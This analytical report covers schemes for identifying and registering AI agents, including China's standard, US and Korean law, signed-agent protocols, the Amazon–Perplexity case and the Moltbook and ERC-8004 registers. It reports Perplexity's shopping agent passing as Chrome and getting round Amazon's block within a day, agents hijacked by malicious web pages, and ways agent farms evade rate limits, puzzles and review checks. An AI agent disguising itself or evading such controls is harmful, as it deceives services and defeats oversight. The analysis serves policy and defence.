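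The reasons given for China's standard are mostly commercial. A shared framework should let agents work safely across different companies' systems, and firms could cut costs and development time by using standard components instead of building their own. Estonia's agent code is meant to let a tax office see that software is acting for a particular person. A Chinese identity code would also help one company's agent recognise another's in dealings that involve no member of the public.

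It is less clear whether companies have to comply. China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards. Cao calls this one a guideline and describes what it would allow businesses to do, which sounds more like a recommendation than a legal duty. Recommended standards can still be hard to avoid, since a regulator or large state customer may ask for them.

Accountability depends heavily on what someone has to prove before a code is issued. If a technology company can issue codes to its own agents, a code can be traced only as far as that company's customer records, as in the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues.

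In China those customer records are likely to contain a real name. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required internet companies to verify users' identities before letting them publish or send messages. In 2025 the government added a national online identity, which people can use to prove who they are without giving their details to each website. An agent standard therefore doesn't need its own identity check to link an agent to a person, as long as it connects the agent to an account covered by the real-name rules. The link from credential to registrant could be very strong, but the account holder can still be a straw registrant, and neither the standard nor the real-name rules reveal who is giving the agent its instructions.

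### A US bill on access for agents

The best-known plan for a federal law on agents in the United States comes from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported on 29 June that he was preparing legislation and that the technology publication The Information had seen a draft. Warner had not yet introduced the bill in the Senate at that point.

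The draft addresses how users can keep their information confidential and whether companies such as Meta and Google may slow down or obstruct agents from other services. A Senate aide gave the example of a person who wants an outside agent to buy something on Facebook Marketplace. Warner had already proposed a similar right in the Access Act, reintroduced in 2025, which would let users choose an agent to act for them on social networks.

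Some platforms would rather keep such agents out, because agents don't look at advertisements and fewer human visitors could mean less revenue. Amazon has changed its code to block competing agents, although its chief executive has said he is open to allowing some.

None of this amounts to a register, but a right of access would make one more important. A platform that has to admit outside agents will want to know who is responsible for them, probably for both good and bad reasons. If the platform also chooses which credentials it accepts, it can use a safety check to exclude competitors. A public register would give a rival's agent a credential that no single platform controls, which is an argument for Hadfield's approach that has little to do with lawsuits. Lawmakers could also offer access in return for registering, since most developers would value access to Facebook Marketplace more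 than a registration number.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea has already tried making people prove their identity before they act online. From July 2007, a law required large websites to verify anyone who wanted to post a comment. Users entered their name and resident registration number, the 13-digit number that every citizen has, and the site checked that they matched. Users could then post under a nickname. The law at first covered the biggest portals and news sites, and from 2009 it covered any site with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

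The policy was meant to reduce abuse, after several cases in which online mobs had hounded people. It had little effect by the government's own measure. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13% in 2008, a change small enough that it could easily have another cause.

Academic research was somewhat more favorable to the law. Cho, Kim and Acquisti, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), found less swearing overall after the law took effect, but the change came mainly from people who seldom commented. The heaviest commenters carried on much as before, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that registration will deter agent farms.

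Foreign companies could also stay outside the system. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the South Korean version of YouTube so that it wouldn't have to verify names. Users who chose another country in their settings could still post.

In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million. The stolen files included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Many Korean sites had asked for registration numbers anyway, but the law required sites to go on checking identities and gave them a reason to keep the results. The leak also weakened the check, because anyone who obtains a name and its matching number can register as somebody else on a site that accepts the pair as proof.

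On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim but objected to the means. Police could already trace offenders through their internet addresses, and victims could have a post removed or sue for damages. The court saw no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage.

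The court weighed this uncertain benefit against some definite harms. The rule discouraged people from speaking, including the great majority who had nothing unlawful to say. Foreigners without a registration number had trouble posting. Every site that stored identities risked leaking them. Restricting anonymous speech required a clear public benefit, and the government hadn't shown one.

The Korean case is limited evidence about agents for two reasons. First, the regulator counted malicious comments, most of which presumably came from individuals using one account each rather than from farms running many. Requiring a separate name and number for each account makes 1,000 accounts harder to get than one, even if it doesn't change how individuals behave. The regulator's count doesn't measure that added difficulty. Second, matching a name to a number is a weak test. Estonia's ID card would have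 withstood the 2011 leak, because knowing what is printed on a card isn't enough to log in with it.

The court's point about internet addresses applies better to agent registers. Chan and colleagues conceded that police might trace a phone scam through these addresses without an agent ID. Where that is true, a register can be justified only by the extra cases it helps solve, not by all the cases where a name would be useful.

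### Privacy and surveillance

An agent register could expose more than who comments on the news. If every service records the same code, anyone who combines the records can link Jaan's errands, which is the danger Flanagan described. The state is well placed to do this because it holds the register and can often compel services to hand over their logs. China's unified framework, combined with real-name accounts, could let officials trace an agent's activity to a person even if the agent's code contained no name. People with a lawful reason to hide, such as a whistleblower who uses an agent to collect documents, would lose the most.

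Defenders of registers usually answer that the state can restrict who looks at the data. Estonia already lets residents see which officials have viewed their data in many state databases, and an agent register could work the same way. Reason Reserve's principles include purpose limitation, which means a service may use data only as far as a task requires. These protections are useful against a curious official, but they do much less against a government that changes the rules, and they don't help once the data has been stolen.

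The pairwise identifiers from the August workshop would stop a pharmacy and a bank from matching their records on Jaan. But they would also stop services from matching their records on an agent farm, which would stay hidden unless someone at the register looked for it. Privacy-preserving proof of personhood, such as World ID's, is meant to avoid this conflict by showing that a credential belongs to one unique person without revealing who.

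Another common reply is that registration is voluntary, as it would be under the Estonian bill. This holds only as long as refusing has no consequences. If banks and airlines began turning away agents without a code, Jaan would have very little practical choice about registering, even though the law didn't require it. Hadfield's proposal would deliberately create this pressure by penalising businesses that fail to check.

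A better defence is to limit the register to occasions when people must identify themselves anyway. The tax office already knows who Jaan is when he files a return, so it learns little more from being told that his agent filled in the form. Estonia's public services differ in this way from the Korean comment sections, where the law took away anonymity that people had been using. But this limit would exclude the flights that Vahtras mentions. An airline needs a passenger's name and a payment, but has no obvious need for a national code that identifies the same person's agent everywhere else.

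## Signed agents in online shopping, and agents that do not declare themselves

An airline with no use for a national code may still want to know whose software is filling in its booking form. Engineers and card networks have built a way to find out without a government register, in which the company that runs an agent signs what the agent sends. This works only if the company wants its agent to be recognized. Since August 2025, Amazon has been fighting over agents whose makers don't want them to be recognized.

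### How a website recognises a signed agent

A request to a website normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it. Any program can send any name, so the name "Chrome" is weak evidence that a shop's visitor is using Chrome. Web Bot Auth, a protocol for automated visitors, adds a signature that only one operator can produce. Meunier (2025), an engineer at the network company Cloudflare, announced the first drafts on an internet standards mailing list, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has since taken up the work. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which is still a draft.

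The operator creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. When its agent asks a shop for a page, the operator's software signs parts of the request with the private key. According to the guide *web-bot-auth*, this adds two or three lines to the request: a list of the signed parts, the signature itself and, ideally, the address of the public key. The shop fetches the key and tests the signature. The test fails if anyone has changed the signed parts or used a different key. Because the signed parts include the shop's web address, a dishonest shop can't copy the signature and use it elsewhere.

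A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever controls the keys published at a domain such as agents.example. This is useful to the shop if the domain belongs to a well-known AI company, but the signature would be just as valid if someone had recently bought the domain under an invented name.

The signature also identifies only the operator. An AI company can sign for a million customers with one key, so the shop can't tell from the signature whether two orders came from two people or from one person with two accounts.

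### A purchase under Visa's protocol

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature and adds information about the customer and the payment.

Suppose Priya tells a shopping assistant to buy running shoes for up to €90. Visa has already approved the assistant and put it in a registry. When the assistant opens a shoe shop's website, it sends a signed request that includes a statement that it wants to look at or buy a particular product. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* explain that the shop reconstructs the text the agent should have signed, then tests the signature with the agent's public key. The shop can leave this to the company that delivers its web pages. Either way, the agent must also be on Visa's list of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

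The assistant also sends data that lets the shop check whether Priya has an account there. If she does, the shop can treat her as a logged-in customer. At checkout, the assistant presents a payment token in place of her card number. The shop submits the token, and Priya's bank approves or refuses the payment.

Visa presents the protocol as proof that an agent has its user's permission, but the shop didn't see Priya type her instructions. If the assistant read €90 as €190, its signature would still be valid, and only a limit on the token or a query from the bank would stop the purchase. The research design by South and colleagues handles this better because the user signs the limit.

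Even so, accountability for a purchase is fairly good. Priya's bank normally had to verify her identity before giving her a card, and card companies have decades of practice deciding who bears the loss when a thief uses one. But few people shop this way yet. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from generative AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most of the visitors were people researching products rather than agents buying them.

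### What KYA-OS and the Agent Name Service add

Some errands, such as moving a medical appointment, involve no payment, so there is no card linking the agent to a person. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) covers these errands too. Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, designed it as an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Vouched donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, in March 2026, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*.

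Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare the design to a power of attorney, which a stranger can accept because it names both parties and states what one may do for the other. The agent presents a credential for itself, a credential for its user, and a delegation issued by the user. A program called the verifier, often placed in front of the service, checks all three before letting the request through. Priya could allow an agent to move her appointment but not to read her test results. She could also revoke the permission later, and the verifier should then refuse the agent's next request.

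KYA-OS has three levels:

- **Level 1** lets a service start with the login systems it already has.
- **Level 2** requires the service to verify the agent's identifier and the delegation at the time of each request, and it supports revocation.
- **Level 3** adds management of credentials from issue to expiry, and audit records that nobody can alter afterwards.

A service's claim to support KYA-OS therefore means little unless the service also states its level. At Level 1, Priya may have no reliable way to withdraw her permission. The levels also describe how thoroughly a service handles credentials, not how carefully anyone checked the user's identity, so a service could keep perfect audit records about a user whose passport nobody looked at.

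KYA-OS has had little use so far. Keisner and Hobbs, who both work for Vouched, mention one online merchant that has let agents make purchases with tools of this kind. They accept that services will still need their own monitoring and defences against abuse.

The Agent Name Service relies on domain names, which most companies already have. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the made-up example of version 1.0.0 of an agent at payments.example.com. A registration authority ties the agent to the domain, and a public log records the registration. Another agent can then check that the registration is current and that the agent it is dealing with holds the right key. The version number suggests that the name belongs to a release of the software rather than to one running copy, so it wouldn't help a site count agents. The specifications are still drafts.

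This check is useful against impersonation because a fraudster who copies a bank's name without controlling its domain would fail. But the fraudster could register a similar-looking domain and pass, and would then need to fool only the person or program reading the name.

| Scheme | Who verifies a human or legal identity? | Who checks the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Nobody. The signature leads to a web domain. | Each shop decides which domains to trust. |
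| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves the agent, and the bank that issued the card verifies the cardholder. | Regulators supervise the bank. Shops have to rely on Visa's judgement of the agent. |
| KYA-OS | Whoever issues the user's credential. At Level 1 this may be an ordinary login provider. | Each service decides which issuers to accept. |
| Agent Name Service | Nobody. The registration authority ties the agent to a domain. | Anyone can look for false registrations in the public log. |

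Visa earns money when people buy things, so it has a reason to approve agents that bring in sales, although merchants would trust it less if fraud became widespread. Its decisions on agents will affect more shops if the common framework it is planning with Mastercard and Ant International goes ahead.

An agent farm could pass several of these checks without forging anything. Its operator could buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Visa's scheme is harder for a farm to pass because each purchase needs a working card, but a straw registrant with a bank account could supply one.

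### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An operator that expects a shop to turn its agent away can leave the agent's requests unsigned. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Amazon receives requests from the user's computer, through the user's login.

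Amazon and Perplexity first clashed over orders that Perplexity was placing for its customers in November 2024 through a small number of Amazon accounts it managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. Amazon could identify the account holder but not the real buyer, who might then have trouble returning the goods. Perplexity agreed to stop. Its Comet browser later placed orders through the buyers' own accounts, but identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got round it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

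Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet agent in November 2025. It argues that a shop can't monitor or restrict an agent that doesn't identify itself. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and complains that it may not choose the best price or offer to add an item to an existing delivery. The security argument is much stronger than the complaint about service, since customers can judge whether an assistant shops well. Amazon also has its advertising revenue, which outside agents threaten, and its own assistant, Rufus, to protect. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports critics' fear that disclosure rules could shield Amazon from competition.

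Perplexity argues that an agent has the permissions of the person it works for. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a saved address at the checkout. This is a reasonable argument for letting the agent in, but it doesn't explain why Comet had to pass as Chrome. It probably did so because Amazon would otherwise have blocked it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

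The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference. The judge's order would have temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), but stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect.

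At the appeal hearing in June, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. On 4 August the three judges, including Tung, took a different view and threw out the order. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They reasoned that the user accessed Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

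The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they weren't creating a new legal regime for agents. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

In the latest ruling in the case, on 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August decision rested on what those servers did and didn't do,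 so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn. An appeals court held that copying public pages wasn't unauthorised access under the hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But Amazon's terms bind its customers, so it may have an easier claim against the people using Comet than against the company that made it, and few shops want to sue their customers.

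### Why agents stay undeclared

The ruling leaves responsibility for access with someone Amazon can usually find. A Comet user has an Amazon account with a name, a delivery address and a card, so Amazon can trace an order whether or not the agent declared itself. But it can't tell who or what placed the order. If Priya says she never ordered a second pair of shoes, the record looks the same whether she clicked, the Assistant made a mistake, or a malicious web page hijacked the Assistant.

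The decision also gives developers a reason not to run agents on their own servers, where agents can most easily sign their requests and so be recognised. Ropes & Gray advise that an agent which contacts a shop from the company's servers may face a different result in court, and that designs in which the user's device makes the contact are less likely to cause trouble.

Amazon's policy gives operators another reason not to declare their agents, since a declared agent is easier to block. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson who wants outside agents to operate openly and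 respect a shop's decision to refuse them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

The Muse block shows that a shop can sometimes recognise an undeclared agent, since Amazon put a warning in front of Muse's users. It is uncertain how long shops will be able to do this. Perplexity got round the barrier in less than a day in 2025, and an agent farm would have less to lose by trying than Perplexity, a known company with lawyers and a reputation.

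### Limits on actions instead of identity

Loosemore plans for a future in which agents declare themselves and for another in which many don't. Before a declared agent takes any consequential action, the service should verify the operator's signature, confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired, and apply the service's own limits. The user then gets a receipt and can challenge what happened. Of these checks, only the service's own limits work on an undeclared agent in the user's browser.

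Suppose Priya's bank allows €200 a day to new payees and asks her to confirm anything larger. If a hijacked agent tries to send €5,000 to a stranger, the bank stops the payment without knowing an agent is involved. Registering the agent adds little for this kind of harm, because the bank already knows whose account it is and the limit prevents the loss. A register only helps to decide who is responsible for a loss after it has happened.

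The confirmation has to reach Priya herself. An agent that controls her browser may be able to open her email too, so a click on an emailed link doesn't prove that she confirmed anything. The bank would need a check the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint or a separate card reader. Even then, Priya may approve requests without reading them, as South and colleagues warn.

Limits also inconvenience people who don't use agents, because the bank can't tell them apart from people who do. One remedy would be to relax the limits for agents that sign. For example, a service could allow €200 without a signature and €1,000 with a signature and a checkable permission. Honest operators would then have a reason to declare themselves, and services could leave registration voluntary.

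Limits are only partly effective against an agent farm. In terms of Margolin and Levine's test, a limit on actions reduces the value of an attack, while registration raises its cost, so each can partly replace the other. Suppose a shop refunds purchases of up to $15 without asking for the goods back, and an identity costs a farm $20. A farm that makes one false claim per identity loses $5 on each. But if it uses the same identity at ten shops, it collects $150, and each shop sees only one claim within its limit.

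The shops could catch this by comparing records about their customers. Registering agents wouldn't catch it, because the farm's software would run in ordinary browsers and omit the register's code. The shops need to know that ten accounts belong to one claimant, and it doesn't matter to them whether a person or a program filled in the refund form.

Some actions can't have a useful limit. Deleting a hotel review does little to undo the damage once people have read it. A public body can't limit complaints the way a bank limits transfers, because people have a right to complain. Loosemore describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. The cases Loosemore found involve people, professional representatives and campaigns using AI, not agents acting on their own, and Loosemore accepts that "know your agent"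 checks won't deal with all of the pressure. A tax office normally knows who is objecting and which property the objection concerns, so registering every agent involved might not reduce the number of objections it has to answer.

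## Registers open to anyone: Moltbook and Ethereum's agent registry

Two registers opened in the last week of January 2026 and let almost anyone register an agent. One belonged to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The other, ERC-8004, is a standard for registering and reviewing agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Neither verified who was registering, so they are the best evidence so far of what happens to an agent register when extra identities cost almost nothing.

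### How Moltbook registered agents

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of communities, but people are only supposed to watch. Many of its agents use OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the owner's computer and carries out routine tasks at intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program could register an agent with a single request, without logging in. A human then verified the agent by email and a post on X.

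Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) let each X account claim one agent. But linking an agent to a human was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so the register could contain agents with no owner. The terms also made AI agents "responsible for the content they post" and asked owners only to monitor and manage them, which would have been little help to a person harmed by a post.

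### What Wiz found

The security firm Wiz examined the site at the end of January. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, says that the 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register, so a simple program could have added millions more. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

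The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner is good evidence that anyone could inflate Moltbook's register, but weak evidence that a typical owner was running 88 active agents. If Moltbook enforced its rule of one agent per X account, at most about 17,000 agents had an owner on record and nearly 1.5 million had none. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also counts only about 185,000 agents that ever posted or commented, roughly 12% of those registered.

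Wiz also found a database key in the site's public code, which would have been harmless if Moltbook had set rules on what the key could open. Without those rules, anyone could read the secret keys of all 1.5 million agents, along with 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. A stranger with an agent's key could post as that agent. Strangers could also edit existing posts, which Wiz tested by changing one. Moltbook closed all of these holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

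Because the keys were exposed, anybody could have posted under an agent's name, so a post couldn't be reliably tied to the holder of that agent's credential. Open registration meant that the credential couldn't be reliably tied to whoever had registered the agent either, and this would have been true even if the database had been secure. Repairing the database didn't fix the registration problem, and later in February the homepage was advertising more than 2.8 million agents.

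Moltbook's lack of a check on whether posters were AI mattered less for accountability, because someone who loses money to a scam there needs to find the scammer, whether a person or a program wrote the post.

### What Moltbook changed

Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access token. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated the site's later changes and measured their effects using archived copies of its instructions to agents.

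A limit of 100 comments a day appeared on 31 January. It can't have been enforced well, because on 5 February four accounts posted about 118,000 comments between them. On 8 February Moltbook restricted new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average agent's first-day activity fell by 88%. But the restriction applied to each account separately, and a farm could get round it by registering more accounts or by waiting a day.

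On 25 February Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible. Over the next week, daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook had relaxed its guidance on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it clearly didn't keep spammers out. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) had already found that a person or an AI model could pass the site's earlier test, and recorded spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Douceur's objection to puzzles as a test of identity applies here too.

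Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In an internal post quoted by TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the register as one "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Days later, new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. This is better than holding the agent responsible, but a claimant still has to find the user.

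### How many Moltbook accounts were independent?

Most researchers have tried to measure whether a person was steering each account. Li's method relies on OpenClaw's schedule, under which an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person who intervenes makes the timing uneven. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, give or take ten minutes, scores around 0.04, while an account that posts five times in an hour and then waits two days scores nearly 2.

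Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by humans (above 1). The rest fell in between. Li could not classify the 82% of authors who had posted too little, and had no set of accounts whose true status was known.

Li's main check used the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% over the first few days. Li attributes the jump to scheduled agents not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the premise of the check.

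Uneven timing is also ambiguous. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may miss its schedule because a laptop shut down or its owner ran out of credit with an AI company. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts and took it as a sign of automation, since many of these accounts acted in bursts less than a second apart. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two timing tests to the same sample of accounts. One flagged 8.8% as possibly controlled by humans, and the other flagged 20.1% as influenced by them.

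None of these figures measures how many controllers the agents have. If a farm left 1,000 agents running on a perfectly regular schedule, Li's test would class them all as autonomous. Researchers have to compare accounts with one another to find those with the same controller.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts under different names, accounts active in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names, and agents replying to themselves. It found at least one of these signs in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). One name had 141 numbered variants. In another case, 136 differently named agents posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times.

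*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, with 66.1% of 174,458 active agents flagged as "puppets", meaning coordinated fake accounts. But nearly all of the flags came from rapid bursts of posts or near-duplicate text, and an agent can produce both on its own. The test for many accounts posting together in the same thread caught only 27 agents. The 66.1% is therefore better evidence that the accounts are automated, which is expected on a site for AI agents, than that they share an operator.

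Zerhoudi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all to exactly one, and concluded that there were "no bot farms". That doesn't follow, because Moltbook allowed only one agent per X account. A farm that obeyed the rule would have used a separate X account for each agent and produced the same pattern. Of the linked X accounts, 71.1% had no biography and no picture of their own, and the median account had no followers. Many of these accounts may belong to real people who joined X just to claim an agent, but a farm's accounts would look the same.

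The four accounts that flooded the site on 5 February are a more convincing case. They wrote about a third of the comments Li had collected up to then. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but concedes that there could have been several operators, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

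### What an ERC-8004 entry proves

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers. People use it through wallets, which are pairs of cryptographic keys that anyone can create without giving a name. To register an agent under ERC-8004, a wallet holder pays the network's transaction fee and receives a numbered token. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.

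Every registration and review comes from a particular wallet, so each action can be reliably traced to a credential, though the credential can be traced only as far as the wallet. An entry proves that somebody with the right key registered something, but not who that person is or even that the agent exists. The token can also be sold, and because reviews are attached to the agent's number, a buyer would presumably get the seller's good reputation too.

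For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum and two related networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
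| Reviewers linked by shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a file, and nearly half came from bulk transactions that registered up to 182 agents at once. The top 1% of wallets on Ethereum held 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent, since a company may register agents for its customers. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate wallets.

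### Agents that praise one another

ERC-8004 bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but the rule only compares wallet addresses. Suppose Tomas has ten wallets and registers one agent with each. If every wallet gives top marks to the other nine agents, the rule blocks none of the reviews, and each agent has nine excellent reviews from what look like nine customers. At the median price on Base, all 90 reviews cost about 24 cents. The formula for an agent farm's daily cost gives a tiny result here because an identity costs almost nothing and no registrar removes bad ones.

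Tomas may not need that many. The register's built-in summary takes a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. To move an agent with *n* reviews averaging *m* to a target score *t*, one new review has to give

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this, but the median agent would still need only one extra top rating to reach a score of 90. The standard warns against averaging everybody's reviews and relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of trusted reviewers didn't exist yet.

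To see whether people were exploiting these weaknesses, Xiong and colleagues traced the wallet that first sent money to each reviewer. A new wallet needs cryptocurrency to pay fees, and an operator with 100 wallets often fills them from one source. The researchers grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet, which produced the high percentages in the table. On BNB Smart Chain, only 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 reviews.

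Shared funding doesn't prove there is a farm, since two strangers may have withdrawn money from the same exchange, but other evidence also suggests farming. The largest groups reviewed long lists of agents using the same scores and labels, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each network included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Where an agent had both suspect and other reviews, the suspect ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The stakes were small. The median agent on Base whose payments could be traced had received 70 cents.

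Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a payment or task with each review. This would stop idle spam but do less against Tomas, whose wallets can pay one another and lose only the fees. They also propose limiting the influence of each controller instead of each wallet. This addresses the real problem, that one person can control many wallets, but it would require either proof of personhood, such as World ID's, or a reliable way of grouping wallets. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a third approach, in which honest agents decide how much trust to extend to a whole neighbourhood of the network. Adding false identities inside that neighbourhood doesn't increase the total trust it receives.

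### How cryptocurrency projects hunt for farms

Cryptocurrency projects have years of experience grouping wallets by owner because they give away money. In an airdrop, a project sends free tokens to its early users' wallets, so someone who used it through 500 wallets may collect 500 shares. *Airdrops* (2023) cites a public warning about 21,877 wallets that one person allegedly ran on the network zkSync. An updated version also cites a page for reporting Sybil accounts, published in 2024 by LayerZero Labs, which connects blockchains.

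Investigators usually start by tracing money. *ZAPs* (2026) groups wallets by their first funder, then checks whether the wallets in each group behave unusually alike. A farm can hide the connection by sending funds through an exchange, so *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) ignores funding and compares what the wallets do. Two histories with the same patterns, compressed together, take up little more space than one compressed alone. If 60 wallets each swap a token, move it to another network and lend it out, in that order, their histories compress very well together. The method produces candidates for investigation but doesn't establish guilt.

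Some projects have asked the public to help find Sybil accounts. Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between networks, let anyone take part in its search. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) reports that later projects copied Hop's list and disqualified the same addresses from their giveaways. The paper calls this inappropriate, particularly for wallets operated by hand, because without matching sequences of activity and regular transfers, it is hard to be sure that an account belongs to a farm. A person wrongly listed by Hop could therefore miss out on giveaways from projects that had never investigated them.

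A giveaway by the exchange Binance had a better procedure. According to *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025), investigators found suspects through clustering and manual analysis, and the suspects could then appeal. The final data contained 193,701 addresses, including 23,240 confirmed Sybil addresses. But "confirmed" included everyone who didn't appeal, and some honest people may have missed the notice or decided the tokens weren't worth the trouble.

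Even measured against those labels, an existing clustering method called Trusta made many mistakes. About a fifth of the addresses it flagged weren't confirmed Sybils, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. At that rate, flagging 20,000 wallets would mean wrongly accusing about 4,000. The same mistakes in an agent register could cut off someone's business, which is more serious than losing a free token.

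Honest agents are also more likely than honest people to behave alike. Thousands of Moltbook agents fetched the same checklist from the site every 30 minutes and followed it step by step. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates accounted for 85.2% of the registered agents with usable descriptions, and many of those may belong to separate customers of the same service. But a farm can tell its agents to write differently from one another, as the operator of the four Moltbook accounts may have done.

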